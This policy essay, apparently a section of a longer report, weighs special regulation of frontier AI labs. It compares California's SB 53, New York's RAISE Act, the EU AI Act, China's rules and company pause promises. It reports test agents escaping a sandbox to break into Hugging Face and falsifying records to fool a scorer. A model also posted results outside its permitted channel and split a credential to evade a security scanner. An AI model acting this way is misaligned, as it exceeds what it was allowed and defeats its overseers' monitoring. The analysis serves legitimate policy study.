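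Suspicion of the labs can also go too far. *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) links to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asks in its title whether the Hugging Face attack was "a very bad marketing stunt". Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and outside investigators later examined the agents' records.

The lobbying record is some evidence against the charge that special rules are simply a gift to the largest companies, because one would expect companies that benefited from such rules to lobby for stronger ones. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, says that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to work against what the companies say in public. Industry pressure also weakened California's law on frontier AI.

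Much depends on how the rules are designed. A high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups but still burden a smaller lab trying to catch up. Amodei would let private organisations do the testing under government supervision. If developers could choose and pay their own testers, lenient testers would get more business, so someone else should assign the testers.

### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the matter. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty was about the course it was already on, and further measurements resolved it. Nuclear war is different because no measurement today could reveal whether it will happen.

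They combine this with the liberal principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count predictions of an AI takeover among such beliefs. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, refer more dismissively to "speculative non-fiction about AGI". Under this principle, a government has to justify a restriction before imposing it, rather than requiring a company to prove first that its work is safe.

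But a 2% chance of an asteroid strike was a good reason to keep watching, and if the estimate had kept rising, governments would have had to prepare before they were certain. With AI, the companies hold most of the evidence, including unreleased models and records of what their agents did. If a government had to show danger before it could demand this evidence, it might never be able to show it. People outside the companies also have a claim to freedom, including freedom from a serious risk they never accepted.

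The rule against burdening people who are not directly responsible also protects AI developers less than it appears to. It keeps a toolmaker from bearing the burden of a criminal's choices, but when a system escapes its developer's control, the developer is directly responsible.

Amodei once shared some of the sceptics' caution. He thought laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably miss the most important risks, so Anthropic first supported transparency. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how much damage frontier models could do to computer security. The evidence is strongest for that risk. He writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. His argument is therefore a stronger case for compulsory testing than for a halt, and in June he said tougher measures should wait until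 the dangers were clearer.

### A biased hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses AI to screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and the tool passes 300 of the men and 150 of the women. Women pass at half the rate of men, below the four-fifths ratio that American employment lawyers have traditionally used as a warning sign. A court or regulator can examine the results, then order the employer to stop using the tool and compensate the applicants.

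Rules on use work well here because the employer is identifiable and can probably pay, and the harm is measurable. Stopping the training of frontier models would not help these applicants, especially if the tool runs on an old statistical method. But a regulator should be careful about treating everything in hiring as high-risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software that only reads scanned documents is much less consequential than software that rejects candidates.

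Applicants may not know that an AI tool rejected them, so the law may need to require disclosure and audits. Arguments that AI is a normal technology are no reason to oppose such laws. A legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not extend to laws against the harms AI is causing now.

### A model that causes harm during testing

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for rules on use, because OpenAI had no customer for the test. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure how well they could hack.

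Ordinary law offers some help. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that the same break-in by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law mainly targets intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, which might be enough when the damage is small. California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running.

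Resilience worked fairly well. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and a school or small hospital might not have noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

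The attack weakens the argument about capability and power. The agents got into Hugging Face by exploiting software flaws, not because anyone had given them access after they performed well on less important tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had isolated its agents badly, a familiar kind of engineering failure. OpenAI has admitted that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

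Supporters of rules on use could also count testing as a use and regulate it. That seems sensible, but it would mean rules inside AI companies before a product exists, which is much of what supporters of special treatment want. Even Bailey (2026), at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the incident raised important governance questions.

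### What could the two sides agree on?

Better incident reporting is the easiest place to start. Public records depend heavily on the press, which hears about only some incidents. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), for example, is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. It lists breaches at two companies, Hugging Face and Modal, but confusingly adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. Companies could instead report serious incidents and near misses, including those in internal tests, directly to a regulator, along with the number of tests they had run. Regulators could then tell whether escapes were becoming more common or companies were just testing more.

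Narayanan and Kapoor also support outside audits and legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids test their security, which would be useful whether an attack came from a criminal or a misaligned model. The research organisation RAND (2026) gives an economic reason for such work: if damaging AI incidents persist, the value of AI will depend on how much of its benefit remains after the costs of those incidents.

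Open models are much harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available so that no small group controls it, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They do not think compromise would resolve the disagreement.

The normal-technology view would look much weaker if AI made AI research faster and faster at several labs without a matching increase in computing power, or if agents kept running on outside computers despite determined efforts to remove them. AI that could reliably persuade people to act against their own interests would also contradict one of the view's main predictions. The case for special rules would weaken if research gains levelled off, and if better isolation and monitoring made escapes rare even as models became more capable. Slow adoption in offices would be weak evidence for either side about what might happen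 inside a lab.

Some predictions will soon be testable. In the debate hosted by Patel, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he expected that by next year AI could beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, Kokotajlo's forecast will have been wrong, but the danger may still come later.

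## Which companies do today's laws single out, and what must those companies do?

California, New York and the European Union already have special rules for developers of the largest general-purpose models. Most of these concern disclosure. Companies must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, publish part of the explanation and report serious incidents. The EU can also make a company take a model off the market, but none of the three requires permission before training begins.

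### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must:

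- publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from internal use;
- follow that framework, review it every year and justify any material change publicly within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
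- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their reports on new models need only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

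California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of the year's total. The law makes a company's safety promises enforceable, but the company decides what to promise. If its framework commits it to stop training at some level of capability, California can fine it for continuing. SB 53 does not require such a commitment, and a company that has made one can later remove it and publish its reasons.

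The incident rules are also narrow. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. This is the closest match for the falsified records in the Hugging Face attack, but the state would have to show that fooling an automated scorer materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

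The public will learn little from the reports themselves, because California exempts them from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without company names.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators first passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

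The amendment replaced most of the text with language close to California's law and removed the prohibition on release. It also removed mandatory outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original law covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The final version drops the cost test and adopts California's definitions, including its $500 million revenue test.

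New York is still stricter in a few respects. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident once it knows enough to reasonably believe one has happened. In California, a developer can choose its own reasonable schedule for summaries of internal risks, but in New York the schedule must be agreed with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also make further rules. This specialised office may get better at judging these documents than California's emergency agency, which also handles wildfires. The fines are no heavier than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the cap at $1 million per violation.

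### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many uses of AI, but its strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on evidence such as test results and the number of users.

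Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses, such as hiring software, and left the 10^25 presumption in place.

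The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the American maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These powers mostly start when a model reaches the market. The Act excludes research and development before that point, and lawyers disagree about how much internal deployment it covers. But companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice the Commission published in July 2025 agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to a conditional pause, though signing is voluntary, Meta refused, and each signatory sets its own criteria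 for acceptable risk.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, requires a report within five days even if nobody is hurt. California would require a report on such a theft only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

### China

China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to models of any size. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The state can therefore block a chatbot over its political content. The rules do not cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

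China's generative AI rules do not contain a compute threshold, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions a draft Chinese AI law that does. On paper, a Chinese company has to do more before releasing an ordinary chatbot than an American company does, but neither needs permission to train a much more powerful model.

### The White House Accord

The US has no federal law specifically for frontier labs. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord concerns AI in general, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a four-point plan based on internal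 controls and independent audits.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

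A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, since the accord sets no date for finishing an audit. The companies' promises are also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises might be sued for deceiving customers or investors, but nothing prevents a company from withdrawing openly.

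| Rules | Who is covered | Main requirements | Can an authority stop training, internal use or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks, incident reports within 15 days | No; fines only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, for models developed or operated in New York | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | No; fines only |
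| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Release: yes. Training: no. Internal use: disputed |
| China's generative AI rules | Services offered to the Chinese public | Security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion | Release: yes. Training and internal use: no |
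| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Safety team, external auditor, controls, board review | No |

The US government has more power than the table shows. During the summer, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Those controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and officials can use them without publishing a safety standard or explaining what a developer must do to meet it.

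The federal government also has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June. The administration kept the details confidential. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked the president on 9 September to publish them. Secrecy may protect some test methods, but it makes it hard to tell whether officials treat competing companies equally.

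### Bills that would go further

Several American bills would do more than require disclosure. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Developers that released a model without doing so could be fined at least $1 million a day. Another pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would depend heavily on rules for reporting incidents during internal use, because a power to switch a system off is useful only if officials learn in time that the system is dangerous. Federal bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

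Anthropic has also written a bill. A leaked draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California uses roughly the same harms to decide what a company must disclose. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that the draft turned the company's June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. The draft left out Amodei's ideas on pacing, partly because Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. Amodei later outlined more ambitious legislation.

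The most demanding proposals are in California, where legislators introduced several bills on 7 December 2026. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, and SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). From 1 April 2027, SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that a very large developer could use for frontier research. It would also impose a waiting period during which a new model could not be used to develop later models. The company could still test the model, train it further, use it for safety and security work, and offer it to customers.

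SB 27 would therefore restrict internal use in a way that no law in the table does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, are excited about the bill's potential to slow AI development, and disclose that they advised one of its co-sponsors. Mowshowitz also supports the bill, though he says a year ago he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to do so.

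### Why most new Claude models fall below 10^26

All of these proposals must define which developers or models they cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, a figure that already looked dated by the end of SB 53's first year. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had used considerably less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

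Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and training a single model with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make it a frontier developer. Kaplan's "most" leaves room for such a model. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses from public information that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold, but this is far from certain.

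But the law does not cover every model a large frontier developer makes. Suppose Anthropic releases a model trained with 6×10^25 operations. It does not have to publish a transparency report for that model, cover it in its safety framework or include it in its summaries of internal risk. If the model is involved in an incident that would otherwise count as critical, California encourages but does not require Anthropic to report it. Anthropic publishes safety information about its models anyway, but a less careful competitor could legally say nothing about a similar model.

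SB 53 bases whistleblower protection on the employer, so a frontier developer's employees keep at least some protection even if one of its models is small. The $500 million revenue test also applies to the company, but it only determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties. No amount of revenue makes a company a frontier developer if all its models fall below 10^26 operations.

The way the law counts operations also produces odd results. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a company uses 6×10^25 operations for initial training and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9×10^25 and the model is exempt. A later update using another 2×10^25 brings the total to 1.1×10^26, and the updated model is covered, even if the update is minor. A far more capable model with a more efficient design could remain exempt.

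A company might also train a large model and use its output to train a smaller one. If the large model took 3×10^26 operations and the small one took 5×10^25, SB 53 clearly covers the large one, but it does not expressly add the compute used to generate that output to the small model's total. The EU Act is broader because its preamble counts generating synthetic data as training compute.

In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish also says that a law based only on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A lower threshold might still not have covered the incident, though, because the law defines incidents narrowly.

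### Would 10^25 be better?

Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. If he is right, many Claude models fall between the two thresholds, while similar models from competitors exceed both. The proposal is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden only others.

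David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. He says leading models use around 10^27, 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, show that most of this year's Claude models used less than a tenth of Sacks's number, so the gap between 10^25 and the frontier is smaller than he supposed, at least at Anthropic.

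Sacks has a stronger argument about start-ups. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 would cost about $140 million, not far from the $100 million test that New York abandoned. These rough estimates leave out salaries, experiments and failed runs. But many start-ups can raise $14 million, and the number that can afford such a run will grow as chips improve.

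In October, Sacks wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A law could address much of this objection by covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations only if their developers also had large revenues or research budgets.

A lower threshold will also go out of date. Nesov estimates that methods developed in 2026 could take only about 10^26 operations to produce a model as capable as one that previously needed 3×10^26. A second threefold improvement would reduce this to roughly 3×10^25, and a third to about 10^25. A model that regulators might want to inspect could then fall just below the EU's threshold, as it could now fall just below 10^26.

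Belfield anticipated part of this problem. He favoured compute thresholds and expected them to rise over time, so they would cover only a few companies. But he assumed computing power would keep driving progress, and acknowledged that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken his proposals. Two years later, Anthropic is asking legislators to lower the threshold.

### Capability as a trigger

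Regulators care about computing power mainly because it indicates what a model can do, so they could directly regulate models that tests show have dangerous capabilities. Such a rule would cover a small model that could find and exploit serious software flaws, but not a large, harmless one. McCandlish wants rules to consider capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well as the size of individual training runs.

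A capability test works poorly as the only trigger, however, because it comes after training and can miss a dangerous ability if the tester gives the model the wrong tools or too little time. Someone also has to choose the tests and update them as models improve. If the developer runs the tests, it has a financial reason not to look hard for a result that would bring extra duties.

The EU's combination of a compute threshold and designation by the Commission is more sensible. The threshold lets companies know before training ends that a model will be covered, and the Commission can still designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to set capability thresholds in their frameworks, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with less compute could show dangerous capabilities on every test and still not count as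 a frontier model under California law.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating AI at the level of the company. In a June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they suggested special rules for companies that spend very large amounts on AI research, for example $1 billion a year. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank's management and reserves as well as its individual products.

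Their main reason is that much of the risk comes from how a company works. A lab may use several models together, apply discoveries from one to another and run research agents it will never sell. Poor security could expose all of them. Regulators who examine one finished model at a time can miss these connections, but if they supervised the company, they could ask about its staff, internal deployment, computer security and plans for the next model.

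This approach would deal well with the gap shown in Kaplan's figures. Anthropic could not escape supervision of an important model by training it efficiently, and regulators would have authority over the OpenAI research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack. Research spending is also a better test than revenue for a lab that has raised billions of dollars but not yet sold anything. Companies know their budgets in advance, and accountants already check their spending.

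The obvious weakness of regulating only the biggest spenders is that a small company could build a dangerous model and be left alone until its budget grew or the model caused harm. It might find a much cheaper training method, copy a larger company's work or modify a model that someone else has published. California's legislators acknowledged this risk in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies might one day need additional legislation.

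Spending can also be hard to define. Google uses AI in search, advertising and many other products, and would have to decide which salaries and computers count as frontier research. A start-up might receive chips from an investor at a discount, or divide its work among several companies. California addresses the second problem by counting affiliates' revenue together, and a spending test would need a similar rule. The threshold would also weaken over time if better methods let companies do frontier research for less than $1 billion.

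Deciding which companies a law covers also doesn't settle what they must do for each model. Requiring the same safety report for a small transcription model and a system that automates AI research would waste time. Regulators would still need a way to decide which models to inspect closely, perhaps by combining computing power, test results and the company's plans for using each model.

SB 27 would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Its limit on research computing would apply to the company's activity as a whole, but its waiting period would apply to each "frontier model". A definition of that term that included only models trained using more than 10^26 operations would exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic released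 in 2026 from the waiting period.

California can correct this in SB 53 too. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider how easily companies can tell in advance whether they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. Companies can predict reasonably well whether they will cross a computing-power threshold, but outsiders have difficulty checking because labs usually keep the figures secret. Public estimates for Claude were typically too high, and outsiders learned this only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

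## Have companies kept their own promises to stop?

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer decides most of what goes in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published such frameworks before the law required them. Each company said it would, or at least might, stop work on a model it could not handle safely.

### How a safety policy works

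The company first names a dangerous capability, such as seriously helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and then tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company must have certain safeguards ready before going further. For biological weapons, these include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

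If its safeguards are late, the company has to wait, so it has a commercial reason to prepare them early. The weakness is that the company picks the capability that triggers the wait, runs the tests, judges the safeguards and can rewrite its own policy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original rule, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

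From October 2024, an exception in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

The company loosened some details of its promises in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. In May it decided that its security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that those few hardly affected the risk.

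Anthropic removed its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its safety policy, released in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

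The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. It now lists recommendations for the whole industry at each threshold, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

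A firm promise to delay remains in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
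- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if even one serious competitor is close behind and careless, which may well be the usual case. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that it is far ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and the current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

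Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important evidence, reviewers with no financial interest in the company must see almost all of the original and publish their comments. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

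Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal nearly three months early by building an automated system that matches or beats outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. But overall, Anthropic now promises more disclosure and less stopping than it did in 2023.

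People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. But a commenter quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, recalls Anthropic employees insisting on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company. Anthropic changed the rule openly, which is better than breaking it in secret, but outsiders cannot rely on a promise to stop if the company can withdraw it when stopping looks expensive.

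### What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold

The change soon mattered. In October Anthropic had told investors that it might be about to meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told them it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

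The policy gives an example of doubling the pace. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that pace means two years' growth in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic had narrowed the threshold in July to exclude cases where AI tools only prevent a slowdown. For example, the threshold would not be met if progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI, and AI kept it at ninefold.

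Anthropic's older policy would have required it to stop if it crossed a threshold like this without the required safeguards, whereas the current one requires it to improve security, monitor its internal AI work more closely and publish more. Even the duties for highly capable models may not apply yet. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because this one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

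### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first written in 2023, reserves its highest rating, "Critical", for models that can, for example, break into well-defended computer systems on their own. In the framework, OpenAI committed to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

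In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. The revision also removed persuasion from the capabilities that OpenAI tracks under the framework.

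Google DeepMind has never promised as much. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 said the company might pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. But in September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

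By early 2026, all three companies had made their precautions depend partly on their rivals. Each exception is reasonable, since a pause by one company might achieve little, but together they mean that one careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had suspended internal use of one model before the attack on Hugging Face. The model could work alone for long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model was told to post its results only on Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to confine it, and posted the results on the public site GitHub as well. On another task, it split an access credential in two so that a security scanner would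 not recognise it.

OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor, so it restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, a day before the public learned that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

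After the attack, OpenAI suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Then, on 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called this perhaps the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

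OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs that did not yet meet its new security standard.

OpenAI set conditions for restarting. Jobs that ran code written by a model needed stronger isolation, and a single breach should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Monitoring, which had focused on internal use and the largest training runs, now had to cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which sufficiently capable models used tools. If the monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. For the largest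 run, OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, but it did not say how much would be enough.

This was the closest, though imperfect, match in 2026 between a company's written promise and its actions. The framework called for a pause in development, but OpenAI stopped only some of its work and let Astra jobs that met the new standard continue. OpenAI could argue that Astra had not clearly reached the Critical level. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra had reached it, but in its own post OpenAI said only that preliminary evidence suggested it might have. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By revising the framework the first time it took effect, OpenAI may be learning from experience or making the next pause easier to avoid. The text of the new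 framework will be better evidence of which it is than the announcement.

Anthropic did not follow. It said its guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

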